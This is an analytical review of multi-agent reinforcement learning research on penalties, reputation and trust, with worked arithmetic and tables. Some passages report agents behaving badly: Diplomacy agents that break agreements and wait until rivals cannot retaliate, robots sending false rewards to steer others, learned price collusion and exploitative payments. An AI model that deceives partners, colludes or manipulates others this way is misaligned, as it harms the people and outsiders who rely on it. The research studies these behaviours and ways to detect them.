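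The strength of agent i's punishment of agent j is a number w_ij between 0 and 1. It is 0 if j's action was not a defection. If it was, then with probability p_ij

w_ij = (predictor's probability for j's action) / (its probability for the most harmful action),

and otherwise w_ij is 0. Agent i's total reward is

r_i − c × (sum of w_ij over all other agents j) − δ × (sum of w_ji over all other agents j),

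where r_i is its reward from the game, c is the cost of imposing a full-strength fine, and δ is the amount that a full-strength fine takes from the offender. The middle term is what agent i pays to punish others, and the last term is what others take from it.

The probability p_ij depends on whether past fines have worked. The agent divides time into windows and records how often j defects in each. Punishment has failed in a window if defections did not fall from the previous window or stayed close to their long-run average, unless they were already rare. In window m, counting from 0,

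p_ij = 1 − (number of failed windows) / (m − 1).

The first two windows always count as successes, so if an opponent defects at a constant rate, p_ij falls to 1/2 in window 3 and 1/10 in window 11.

In Tang and colleagues' formulas, the strength of a fine depends on how harmful the action was, and the chance of a fine falls if defections continue. This doesn't match their description of the method as punishing more frequent defectors more harshly. A persistent defector receives many fines at first and very few later. This saves the punisher money, but it also lets an agent escape punishment by continuing to defect.

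The predictor learned to punish agents more heavily the less they contributed. In a public goods game where agents could contribute 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, it assigned punishment strengths of 1, 0.79, 0.70 and 0 respectively, roughly matching the amount each agent held back.

Tang and colleagues calculated how large a fine, δ, must be to make contributing worthwhile in a public goods game with five agents. Each contribution of 1 triples in value, and the group shares the proceeds equally. A contributor gets back 3/5 of what it puts in, so it loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a free-rider, contributing is better when 4δ exceeds 0.4, so δ must be above 0.1. In simulations, the agents cooperated fully when δ was 0.3 or more, for every punishment cost up to 1.4. When δ was 0.2, they cooperated fully only if the punishment cost was 0.4 or less.

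The main experiments used four games with several steps:

- **Coin Game (2 agents).** An agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was in the partner's colour.
- **Snowdrift (4 agents).** Clearing a pile of snow gives all agents 6 and costs the agent that clears it 4.
- **Stag Hunt (4 agents).** A stag gives 10 points to share but takes at least two hunters, while a single agent can catch a hare worth 1.
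- **Foraging (12 agents).** Some agents can pick forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently reduces the value of everyone else's berries from 3 to 1.

The designers still had to choose the fine for each game, and they set it high enough to offset the gain from defecting. In Stag Hunt, the fine δ was 0.4. Three onlookers can together fine an agent 1.2 for catching a hare, which is more than the hare is worth. But agents can fine only those they can see, so an agent that catches a hare in view of just one other loses at most 0.4 and still makes a net gain.

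The researchers ran every method five times and compared APC with seven others, all of which allowed agents to punish. Plain independent learners kept taking each other's coins and hunting hares. In the Coin Game, a method that rewarded agents for punishing in line with group norms ended with both agents punishing every action and collecting nothing. The strongest of the seven, D3C, has agents mix their rewards. Its agents learned to leave their partner's coins alone, though more slowly than with APC, but did worse than the plain learners in Foraging.

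The researchers also removed parts of APC to see what each contributed. The table gives the group's total reward from the game, not counting the fines or the reward agents lose by imposing them.

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| **Untrained defection predictor** | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| **Punishes every defection it sees** | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

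The trained predictor accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Adjusting the probability of punishment made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting and left little to punish. The adjustment did help against programs that always defected, because an agent without it kept giving up reward to impose fines that had no effect.

APC does not show that agents will choose to punish when doing so lowers their own reward. An APC agent learns only how to play the game, and a fixed formula determines when it punishes, so it cannot learn to leave punishment to others. The predictor also counts harm to the observer as defection. If two agents compete fairly for the same food, each may come to treat the other's eating as defection.

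### Fines that keep pace with rewards

A fine of 1.1 deters an agent from taking a coin worth 1, but not one worth 10. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIVE, a method for settings where rewards grow or shrink during training, for example because a sensor wears out or demand rises. Agents calculate each fine from the difference between their rewards, so nobody has to choose its size.

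After each move, the agents carry out a short exchange:

1. An agent checks whether its reward, together with its prospects, was at least as good as it had expected. If so, it sends the reward to its neighbours as a *request*.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference.
3. The agent adds the lowest reply it received to its reward, and subtracts the lowest reply it sent to others.

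In a two-agent game, suppose the agent keeps defecting on a partner that keeps cooperating. The agent earns 4 and reports it. The partner has averaged 0, so it replies with 0 − 4 = −4. The agent ends up with 4 − 4 = 0 and the partner with 0 + 4 = 4, so the two have swapped rewards. If both cooperate or both defect, the differences are zero and nothing changes. The prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
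|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns an agent 3 more than defecting, whatever its partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten also multiplies the fine by ten. MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed size, needs a token worth at least 1 with the original payoffs and at least 10 with the new ones.

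The complete swap happens only under repeated exploitation. If two agents have cooperated for ten rounds before one first defects, the partner's average after the defection is 30/11, or about 2.7. The defector then receives 2.7 instead of 0, only slightly less than the 3 it would have received by cooperating. It also loses some reward in later rounds if both agents keep sending requests, because its average stays above its partner's. But a defector that waits until the last of 150 rounds loses just 0.02. Altmann and colleagues used the partner's average instead of its latest reward so that a single unlucky outcome would not trigger a large penalty. As a result, DRIVE also penalises honest mistakes and final-round betrayals only lightly.

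DRIVE was tested in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve agents, with 20 runs per experiment. When rewards were constant, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well, with DRIVE slightly ahead in the four-agent Coin Game and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest.

The next experiments changed the scale of the rewards during training in four ways: raising it steadily to five times its original size, shrinking it to about 2%, increasing it in steps starting from ten times the original, or making it swing up and down while fading. The first three changes had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped briefly whenever the rewards came close to zero, then recovered. MATE became much less cooperative in every case except when rewards rose steadily in Harvest, and in some cases did worse than agents without peer penalties.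 LIO, a method in which agents learn how much to reward each other, withstood the changes only in the four-agent Coin Game.

This works only if the agents exchange their rewards truthfully. A defector that sends no request keeps its 4, and its victim gets nothing. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it also forgoes the benefits of the exchange. But in their two-player example, a defector that does send a request ends up with 0, which makes silence look attractive. This need not matter during training, because the designer's program carries out the exchange and the agents cannot change it, though it would matter between agents with different owners.

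In larger groups, a defector's fine depends on the neighbour it has exploited most, so adding neighbours does not reduce the fine. A single honest neighbour can impose it, provided the defector sends its request.

### Penalties through reputation

The methods so far let an agent fine only those it deals with directly or can see. Reputation can extend the penalty to later dealings with others. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid and had each play the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In their method, called LR2, neighbours rate each other after every round, and a reputation between 0 and 1 follows the average of these ratings over time. An agent's reward is

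r × [β + (1 − β) × reputation],

where r is its total from the four games and β is a weight between 0 and 1. With β at 0.6, an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps only 60% of what it earns.

Each agent has one policy for playing and another for rating. It is not told whom to rate highly, but learns which ratings led its neighbours to treat it better after they adjusted their play in response. It is also penalised for disagreeing with how others rate the same neighbour. A moderate weight on agreement worked best, and a heavy one did harm when the temptation to defect was strong.

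Defectors' reputations ended up below 0.1 in every condition the researchers examined, while cooperators' averaged about 0.75 in the hardest one. In that condition, an agent's reward was 1.37 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.33 for cooperating with a defector. These figures help explain where the method stops working. With β at 0.6, a cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 keeps 90% of its reward and a defector with a reputation of 0 keeps 60%. If all four neighbours cooperate, an agent gets 3.60 by cooperating and 3.29 by defecting. If one of them defects, it gets 2.40 by cooperating and 2.47 by defecting. So one defecting neighbour makes defection the better choice for an agent that considers only the current round.

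This fits what Ren and colleagues saw on the grid, where cooperation survived in clusters. The next table shows the share of cooperative moves as the temptation to defect rises, with the other payoffs unchanged. Fixed rules replace the learned ratings in this table.

| | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LR2** | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| **LR2, 10% of agents ignore reputation** | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
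| **LR2, eight neighbours instead of four** | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Fixed rule: cooperating is good, defecting is bad** | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| **Fixed rule: as above, but defecting on a bad agent is also good** | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The paper presents learned ratings as better than fixed rules, particularly when the temptation is strong. But in the table, LR2 does only slightly better than the simplest rule, and at the two highest temptations it does worse than the rule that excuses defecting against a bad agent. Another rule, which also condemns cooperating with bad agents, produced no cooperation.

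Cooperation depended heavily on the weight β, staying above 0.9 at all four levels of temptation when β was 0.5 but reaching no more than 0.15 when β was 0.7. The paper's main comparison is also more favourable than the table, with 98% cooperation at a temptation of 1.3 and a payoff of −0.3 for cooperating with a defector. Under those payoffs, agents that could see reputations but lost no reward for a bad one never cooperated, though they cooperated 95% of the time when the temptation was only 1.1. Seeing reputations was therefore enough when defecting gained little, but the penalty mattered when defecting gained more.

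An agent that cooperates among defectors has negative earnings, so when the reward is multiplied by reputation, a good reputation oddly makes its loss larger.

LR2 agents need to see their neighbours' moves and reputations, and they need others' ratings to measure disagreement. Training also involves calculating how each rating changes the neighbours' play, which requires access to how those neighbours learn. Separately owned agents would be unlikely to share that information.

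### Retaliating against broken agreements

Separately owned agents may also have no way to change each other's rewards, but they can still retaliate within the task, as the unforgiving partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma does. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested such retaliation in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The players negotiate in private before each turn and then all move at once. The rules don't oblige them to keep their agreements.

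The researchers started with agents that had learned to play without negotiating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They froze these agents' policies and added a procedure for making agreements about the next turn. In one version, two agents could agree to leave each other's territory alone, and in the other, they could agree on the exact moves both would make. Agents that could negotiate and always kept their word won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not negotiate.

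A *deviator* makes agreements and then breaks them whenever that looks profitable. The more sophisticated kind simulates the next turn, assuming its partner will keep the agreement, and picks its own best move. These deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that always kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One type of agent refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. The other type, the *sanctioning agent*, went on the attack. After a breach, it chose moves to maximise

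(its own chance of winning) − α × (the deviator's chance of winning),

with α set to 1. This was the stronger defence. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent.

Those deviators broke agreements for even a slight gain, so they provoked retaliation early in the game. The researchers therefore built a deviator that kept every agreement until the immediate gain from a breach was above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below another. They tuned both thresholds to maximise its win rate against six sanctioning agents.

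| Result for the tuned deviator | Agreements to keep the peace | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreements kept** | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| **Extra wins compared with a sanctioning agent** | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| **Average turn of the first breach** | 82 | 93 |
| **Average length of games with a breach** | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| **Share of those games it won** | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions removed nearly all the profit from breaking agreements and made the deviator honest for most of the game. But it still betrayed its opponents, waiting until they were too weak to punish it, as human players of Diplomacy sometimes do. The 53% win rate is probably due as much to that timing as to the betrayal, since an agent whose rivals can barely retaliate is already close to winning.

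The experiment also made breaches unusually easy to detect, because each agreement specified which moves it allowed and every player saw the moves afterwards. An agent that made only the moves an agreement allowed, but misled its partner about its plans, would not have faced sanctions.

Here too, an agent that retaliates against a deviator reduces its own chance of winning. The sanctioning agents kept retaliating because the researchers had programmed them to. When Kramár and colleagues examined what might happen if the agents could change their behaviour, they found that the population was close to an equilibrium but not at one. An agent could gain by breaking agreements itself, or by no longer punishing others when that hurt its own chances too much. The researchers suggest that playing many games against the same opponents might give agents more reason to cooperate, but they did not test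 this.

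## How can penalties between agents be misused?

Agents that penalise one another enforce whatever conduct they have come to expect, good or bad. Their penalties can sustain an agreement that harms outsiders, make a partner work without getting anything in return, or punish agents that have done nothing wrong.

### When the betrayal is a price cut

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each shop 4. Each day a shop charges either 10 or 8. Ten customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. In each cell, the first number is shop A's daily profit and the second is shop B's.

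| | B charges 10 | B charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 10** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **A charges 8** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 10 counts as cooperation. On any single day, a shop earns more by charging 8. But suppose each shop responds to a price cut by charging 8 forever. At γ = 0.9, a shop earns 300 in total by keeping its price at 10, and 40 + 180 = 220 by cutting it. The threat keeps both prices high, and customers together pay 100 a day instead of the 80 they would pay if either shop cut its price.

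A trust penalty would make this worse. An action rule would penalize the price cut as defection against a cooperator, and an outcome rule would penalize the shop for the 30 its rival lost. With any penalty above 10, a shop would do better to match a price of 10, even if it never expected to meet its rival again.

Learning agents can collude without communicating. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning sellers settled on prices above the competitive level and answered price cuts with cuts of their own. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) builds on that result and cites evidence from real markets. In Germany, for example, margins rose where both petrol stations in a local market adopted pricing algorithms. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that its software had helped landlords coordinate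 rent increases.

### Detecting and removing the threat

Sivachandran and Paleja call an arrangement collusive if the threat of punishment sustains it and outsiders do worse than they would if everyone played the single-round equilibrium. The high price in the example meets both conditions.

To find the threat in a learned policy, they compare how an agent acts after its rival has cooperated with how it acts after its rival has defected. The measure is the *total variation distance*:

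D = ½ × (sum over all actions of |probability after defection − probability after cooperation|).

Suppose shop B charges 10 with probability 0.9 after A has charged 10, but with probability 0.2 after A has charged 8. Then D is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. A shop that charges the same price whatever its rival did has a D of 0. An agent has learned a *punishment strategy* if its D is above a chosen threshold.

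With two agents, this test always detects a threat that sustains collusion. If B's behaviour shifts by a distance D, A's average profit can change by at most D times the range of possible profits. In the example, profits range from 0 to 40, and the price war costs a shop 10 a day, so D must be at least 10/40 = 0.25.

The remedy, called CURB, penalises agents for punishing each other by subtracting λD from each agent's reward, where λ is a weight. This alone doesn't guarantee low prices, because two shops that always charge 10 have a D of 0 and incur no penalty. CURB also feeds each agent invented experiences, five in every 100 steps, in which the agent cuts its price and its rival does not retaliate.

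Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB on two Q-learning sellers with 15 possible prices, in 20 runs of 3 million steps. They measured collusion with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Without CURB the index was 0.88, and with a λ of 0.2 or 0.5 it was 0.003 or less. A λ of 0.05 made little difference. At a λ of 0.2, the penalty alone partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the index close to zero. CURB also worked when the sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion between sellers that learned with neural networks.

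In a further test, the researchers forced one trained seller to cut its price. Its rival lowered its price too, and both returned to high prices within a few steps. A rival trained with the penalty did not react.

The paper proves that a large enough λ rules out all equilibria of this kind that depend on threats, but the proof covers only two agents and requires a high λ. In the shop example, λ would have to exceed 40/0.25 = 160, or about 5.3 if profits are divided by the collusive profit, as in the experiments. The experiments used a different pricing game, but they succeeded with a λ of 0.2, which suggests that the proof's condition is much stricter than necessary.

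D measures retaliation, not harm, which is a more serious limitation. Tit-for-tat in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma has a D of 1, the highest possible value, so the same penalty would discourage an agent from defending itself against betrayal. A shop that matches a price cut merely to keep its customers would also have a high D. Sivachandran and Paleja reply that the designer decides what counts as defection and can target only the forms of coordination that hurt outsiders. In their experiments, though, a seller counted as defecting if its price was below the median of recent prices or its quantity was above the median, regardless of customers' losses. The designer therefore has to know in advance which agreements are harmful.

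### Steering a partner with payments and fines

Agents can also use payments to hold an agreement together. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyses repeated games in which users let their learning agents pay one another. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an agent pays its partner 1.1 each time the partner cooperates. The partner then earns 0.1 more by cooperating, whatever the agent does, so it learns to cooperate. The agent earns the most by defecting, which gives it 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 and its partner 1.1. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, but the agent takes nearly all of the gain.

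Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games, payments at equilibrium leave both players at least as well off as without them. This guarantee doesn't extend to outsiders, such as the seller in an auction. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 6, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both bid their true values, the winner pays 6. If the first bidder instead pays the second a small sum to bid nothing, the seller receives nothing. The paper proves that agents in such auctions can reach equilibria in which the seller's revenue falls almost to zero.

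The result for two players assumes that each user fixes the payments and keeps them in place while the agents learn. If the paying agent can change its payments as it learns, it may teach its partner a useful habit and then stop paying. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with LIO, the method in which agents learn how much to reward each other. He measured exploitation as

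max(0, return from learning alone − return from learning with incentives),

where the return with incentives includes any payments received.

The test was a game called Escape Room, in which a door opens only while one agent pulls a lever. The agent pulling the lever loses 1, and the other agent collects a prize at the door. Chelărescu reduced the prize from 10 to 1.1. Agents that learned without incentives stayed where they were and got 0. With LIO, one agent learned to collect the prize while the other kept pulling the lever, even after the incentives had stopped. A lever-puller that receives no incentives gets −1 when it could have had 0, so its exploitation score is 1.

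To stop the exploitation, Chelărescu gave agents an extra action that discards any incoming payment, while the sender still loses what it sent. The exploitation stopped, but the agents also stopped cooperating and went back to staying put. The payoffs left little room for a fair bargain, since a payment had to be at least 1 to offset the loss from using the lever and below 1.1 for the sender to gain anything.

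In Cleanup, an agent collecting apples paid the other to clean the river and finished with −60, while the cleaner finished with 100. Agents that learned without incentives got 5 each. When the collector tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped working. Letting agents refuse payments doesn't address this problem, because the agent that overpays sends them.

These experiments used rewards, but fines could do more damage. Suppose an agent always defects and can subtract 2 from its partner's reward whenever the partner defects, without losing any reward itself. The partner gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − 2 = −1 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. The agent then gets 4 per round and its partner gets 0, whereas without the fine both would defect and get 1. Letting the partner refuse fines would prevent this, but the partner would also refuse fines it deserved.

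*PIMbot* (2023) considers robots that send each other rewards during training. The receivers do not check these rewards, so a self-interested robot can send false ones to steer the others towards whatever benefits it. To discourage the others from acting at all, it has to send a signal much larger than anything they receive from the environment or from each other.

In a separate review of the field, Chelărescu suggests letting agents reject incentives from senders with a bad reputation. This would be more selective than refusing all incentives, if reputations are accurate and agents use them well.

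### Punishing the innocent

An agent that knows another agent's reputation accurately can still punish badly. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied groups of five learning agents that played the prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, the two players could punish each other under *direct punishment*, and randomly chosen bystanders could punish them under *third-party punishment*.

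Each punishment took 10 units of reward from the punisher and 3 from the target. In one version, the punisher got back 7 if its target had defected, a net loss of 3. No group learned to punish, and every group ended up defecting. In the other version, the punisher got back 12, a net gain of 2, and all groups learned to cooperate. A punisher got nothing back for punishing a cooperator, so each such mistake removed 13 units of reward in total.

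With direct punishment, wrongful punishment was widespread until about episode 140, which discouraged cooperation. The agents then learned to punish only defectors. With third-party punishment, they punished more accurately at first and cooperated more, but wrongful punishment never disappeared. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation rose so quickly that the agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Groups with direct punishment therefore earned higher total rewards, even though they cooperated slightly less.

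Each agent also had a public reputation. It rose by 1 when the agent cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. When agents used these scores to choose partners, they learned to choose cooperators. But when the researchers also showed the scores to agents deciding whether to punish, defection spread under both forms of punishment. The researchers conclude that punishment works better when it depends on what an agent has just done than on the agent's history.

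The earlier arithmetic on detection errors suggests why. If agents punish based on reputation alone, an agent with a bad reputation loses 3 whether it cooperates or defects, and one with a good reputation loses nothing either way, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the current round. Cooperating would eventually repair a bad reputation, but slowly, because reputations in this study accumulated over an agent's whole life. An agent that had defected for 1,000 rounds would need about 1,000 cooperative rounds to get back to zero.

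### False accusation and retaliation

Reputations in this study were assumed to be complete and honest, so no agent could falsely accuse another. In practice, reputations may depend on what agents report. Suppose an agent truthfully directs its partner to food worth 3, and the partner eats it but reports finding nothing. A rule that relied on this report would fine the honest agent 3. If the fine went to the partner, as in the transfers used by Schmid and colleagues, lying would double the partner's reward.

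An agent could also gain by damaging a competitor's reputation, since others would then choose the agent as a partner instead. Dasgupta and Musolesi cite research in which people punished high cooperators more when competing to be chosen.

Retaliation could discourage agents from punishing at all. In the study, punishing a defector brought a net gain of 2. If the defector punished it in return once, the punisher would lose 3 and end up 1 worse off than if it had done nothing. But agents in this simulation decided whether to punish based only on the moves in the round they were judging. They had no record of who had punished whom, so they could not learn to retaliate.

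These experiments therefore show wrongful punishment by learning agents, as do those of Schmid and colleagues, in which some agents kept fining cooperators. They do not show false accusation or retaliation against punishers. Dasgupta and Musolesi mention retaliation only as a risk.

A designer can restrict who may punish. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), another study of the prisoner's dilemma, only cooperators can punish, which prevents a defector from retaliating while it is still defecting. In the pricing example, however, the cooperator is the shop that keeps its price high, so this restriction would give the power to punish only to the shop that wants to stop its rival from lowering prices.

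### Whose trust counts, and which agreements deserve keeping

When a shop cuts its prices, its rival trusts it less, but its customers may well trust it more. Whether a trust-score rule penalizes the cut therefore depends on whose trust it tracks. A designer has to specify which people or agents the penalty protects, and decide whether the agreement they rely on deserves protection.

The definition of collusion in Sivachandran and Paleja and the measure of exploitation in Chelărescu both compare an arrangement with what would happen without it. A designer could combine them and penalise a breach only if the arrangement leaves neither the partner nor outsiders worse off than without it. The price agreement fails this test because customers pay 100 instead of 80. Cooperation extracted by fines fails because the partner gets 0 instead of 1. Honest directions to food pass. The lopsided bargain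 in which one agent pays the other 1.1 also passes, so the test does not guarantee a fair division.

The result depends on how the designer estimates what would happen otherwise. In Escape Room with the original prize of 10, agents that learned without incentives both ran to the door and lost 1 each. An agent that pulls the lever for no reward also loses 1, so by this comparison nobody would have exploited it.

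Almost any useful agreement also leaves some outsider worse off. If two delivery firms agree to share vans and lower their prices, their customers gain and a third firm loses business. If penalties applied only to agreements that harm no outsider, either firm's agent could break this one without penalty. To protect the agreement, the designer has to decide to count the customers' savings and ignore the competitor's lost sales.

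## Can agents learn to keep trust without a penalty in the reward?

A designer doesn't need a penalty if an agent already loses more than it gains by breaking trust. The loss may come from the partner cooperating less in future. Designers have also built agents that adjust their behavior to how others treat them, and agents that can make commitments before they act.

### Letting betrayal reduce later payoffs

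Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, describe 20 simulated environments in which agents both cooperate and compete. In five of them, each agent holds a trust score between 0 and 1 for every partner. At each step, an agent decides how much of its resources to contribute to a joint project. The simulator turns the contribution into a signal s, which is positive if the agent gave more than its usual baseline and negative if it gave less. The signal always lies between −1 and 1. The partner's trust T then becomes

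- T + 0.10 × s × (1 − T) if s is positive, and
- T − 0.30 × |s| × T if s is negative.

Trust therefore falls at three times the rate at which it rises, a ratio that Pant and Yu base on research into human relationships. But three good steps don't always repair one bad one. A full defection (s = −1) leaves trust at 0.7T, and each fully cooperative step (s = 1) then closes a tenth of the remaining gap between trust and 1. The number of steps needed to get back to T is

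n = ln[(1 − T)/(1 − 0.7T)] / ln 0.9, rounded up.

| Trust before the defection | Trust after it | Cooperative steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 33 |

An agent has the most trust to lose when its partner trusts it highly, and little reason to hold back once its partner distrusts it. The size of the breach hardly matters. With the published settings, the signal is already −0.96 when a contribution is 2 units below the baseline, even though contributions can go up to 100 in some environments. An agent about to fall slightly short would therefore lose little more trust by contributing nothing.

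The documentation page Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0* explains how trust affects payoffs in one of the five environments, a two-agent game of 100 steps. The simulator multiplies each payoff by 1 + w × trust, where w is a positive weight. If the same rule is applied to the prisoner's dilemma with w = 1, trust at 0.8 and a partner that always cooperates, defecting once gains the agent (4 − 3) × 1.8 = 1.8. It also leaves trust at 0.56 instead of the 0.82 that cooperation would have produced. If the agent cooperates from then on, this difference of 0.26 shrinks by a tenth at each step and adds up to 2.6. Each unit of trust adds 3 to the payoff per step, so the lost trust eventually reduces the agent's later payoffs by 7.8.

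In TrustDilemma, a serious breach also adds 0.5 to a record of reputation damage, and trust can't rise above 1 minus the damage. In the documentation's formula the damage fades by 2% a step, although the ceiling is described as permanent. After one serious breach, trust can't return to 0.8 for 46 steps or to 0.9 for 80. The documentation also gives faster rates for trust itself, 0.15 and 0.45, which keep the three-to-one ratio.

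The other consequence is that the game ends early if average trust falls below 0.05, so the agents lose all later payoffs. The average covers both agents' trust in each other, so it falls that low only when both have little trust left. If one agent always defects and the other always cooperates, the victim's trust falls towards 0 while the defector's rises towards 1. The average then stays near 0.5, and the game continues even though one agent is exploiting the other.

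### Which algorithms kept cooperating?

Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms in these environments. Their report gives the reward each algorithm earned in the trust environments, but not how much it cooperated. The TrustDilemma page gives cooperation rates, but for fewer algorithms. The rate is the share of an agent's resources that it contributed.

| Algorithm | Average return in the trust environments | Final trust in TrustDilemma | Cooperation rate in TrustDilemma |
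|---|---|---|---|
| **ISAC** | 65,496 | – | – |
| **COMA** | 58,567 | – | – |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 44,762 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| **Random** | 32,418 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| **MAPPO** | 28,990 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| **IPPO** | – | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| **Always contributes 75%** | – | 0.68 | 0.75 |

In ISAC and IPPO, each agent learns independently from its own observations and rewards. COMA and MAPPO train agents centrally, also using information about all the agents. Pant and Yu calculated a reference policy from the trust equations that averaged 67,760 on four of the five environments, and ISAC earned nearly as much. In the trust environments, the best independent learner beat the best centrally trained one by 7.7% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 13.1%).

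MAPPO ranks first in the documentation but earns less than random play in the report. The documentation's figures are less reliable. They include a total return of about 113 for two agents that each contribute half their resources, but the same page lists a reward of 85 per agent per step for that choice, or about 17,000 for the pair over 100 steps. The page also reports trust of 0.42 for an agent that always contributes the baseline amount, which should leave trust at its starting value of 0.50. These results therefore don't establish which algorithm sustained cooperation best.

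The rewards in the report's main comparison also encouraged cooperation independently of trust. Each agent received its own payoff plus a share D of its partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates therefore earns 3 + 3D by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so cooperating earns more whenever D is above 1/3, even without trust. Pant and Yu also trained agents on their own payoffs alone, and the median return in the trust environments was then 24% lower. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents cooperated less, because the lower figure leaves out the partner's share. If D were 0.5, the return would fall by 33% even if both agents behaved exactly as before.

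Pant and Yu also tested directly whether an agent could gain by betraying its partners. They had all agents contribute half their resources, then made one defect from some point in the second half of the game. In 504 tests, defecting never benefited the defector at its partners' expense. Gradually reducing contributions over the last fifth of the game was beneficial in six of the 20 environments, but the gain was at most 0.41%.

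Trust can't explain why agents didn't benefit from defecting at the last step, because they had no later payoffs to lose. Another reason may lie in the payoff formula for TrustDilemma. The table shows each agent's own payoff for one step, before the trust multiplier, when the partner contributes 50 out of 100.

| Agent contributes | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 162.4 | 162.4 |
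| 40 | 162.9 | 157.3 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 128.6 |

An agent that contributes nothing immediately loses 62, because its own contribution brings it a large return. If it contributes 40, it gains 0.5 and its partner loses about 5, so only a small, partial breach is profitable, and a share D above about 0.1 removes that gain. This environment resembles a prisoner's dilemma much less than its documentation suggests, and the absence of profitable betrayals there is weak evidence about the power of trust.

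Even with a stronger temptation to break trust, Coopetition-Gym could test only part of the case for doing without penalties. Its designers wrote the rule that lowers payoffs when trust falls, and a learning algorithm can't distinguish that loss from a penalty spread over later steps. The simulations can therefore test whether agents learn to avoid a delayed loss, but not whether a real partner would impose one.

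### Tit-for-tat agents

An agent that retaliates imposes the penalty itself. The earlier calculations used a partner that defects for ever after one breach. This is simple to analyse, but a single accidental breach ends cooperation permanently. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a more forgiving agent for games with many steps, where no single move counts as cooperation or defection.

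They trained two policies by having the agent play against itself. For the cooperative policy, the reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. For the defecting policy, each player earned only its own. The finished agent then plays one game with an unknown partner and switches between the two policies:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each move by the partner, it estimates how much more the partner will earn from that move than from the move the cooperative policy would have made. It adds the difference to a running total, the *debit*.
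3. If the debit passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it had gained.
4. It then returns to cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is enough. If a breach gains the partner 5, and its loss from punishment must be at least 20% larger than that gain, the agent needs to punish it for four rounds at γ = 0.9. The partner loses only 5.42 over the first three rounds, which is less than the required 6, and 6.88 over all four.

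Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a fully informed partner does best to cooperate if, in every state, permanent cooperation is worth at least G/γ more to it than permanent defection, where G is the largest possible gain from a breach and γ is the discount factor. With the usual payoffs, this means 2/(1 − γ) > 1/γ, or γ > 1/3. The threshold is the same for the partner that never forgives, so forgiveness does not weaken deterrence here. The proof assumes that the agent knows both policies' values exactly and that neither player makes mistakes.

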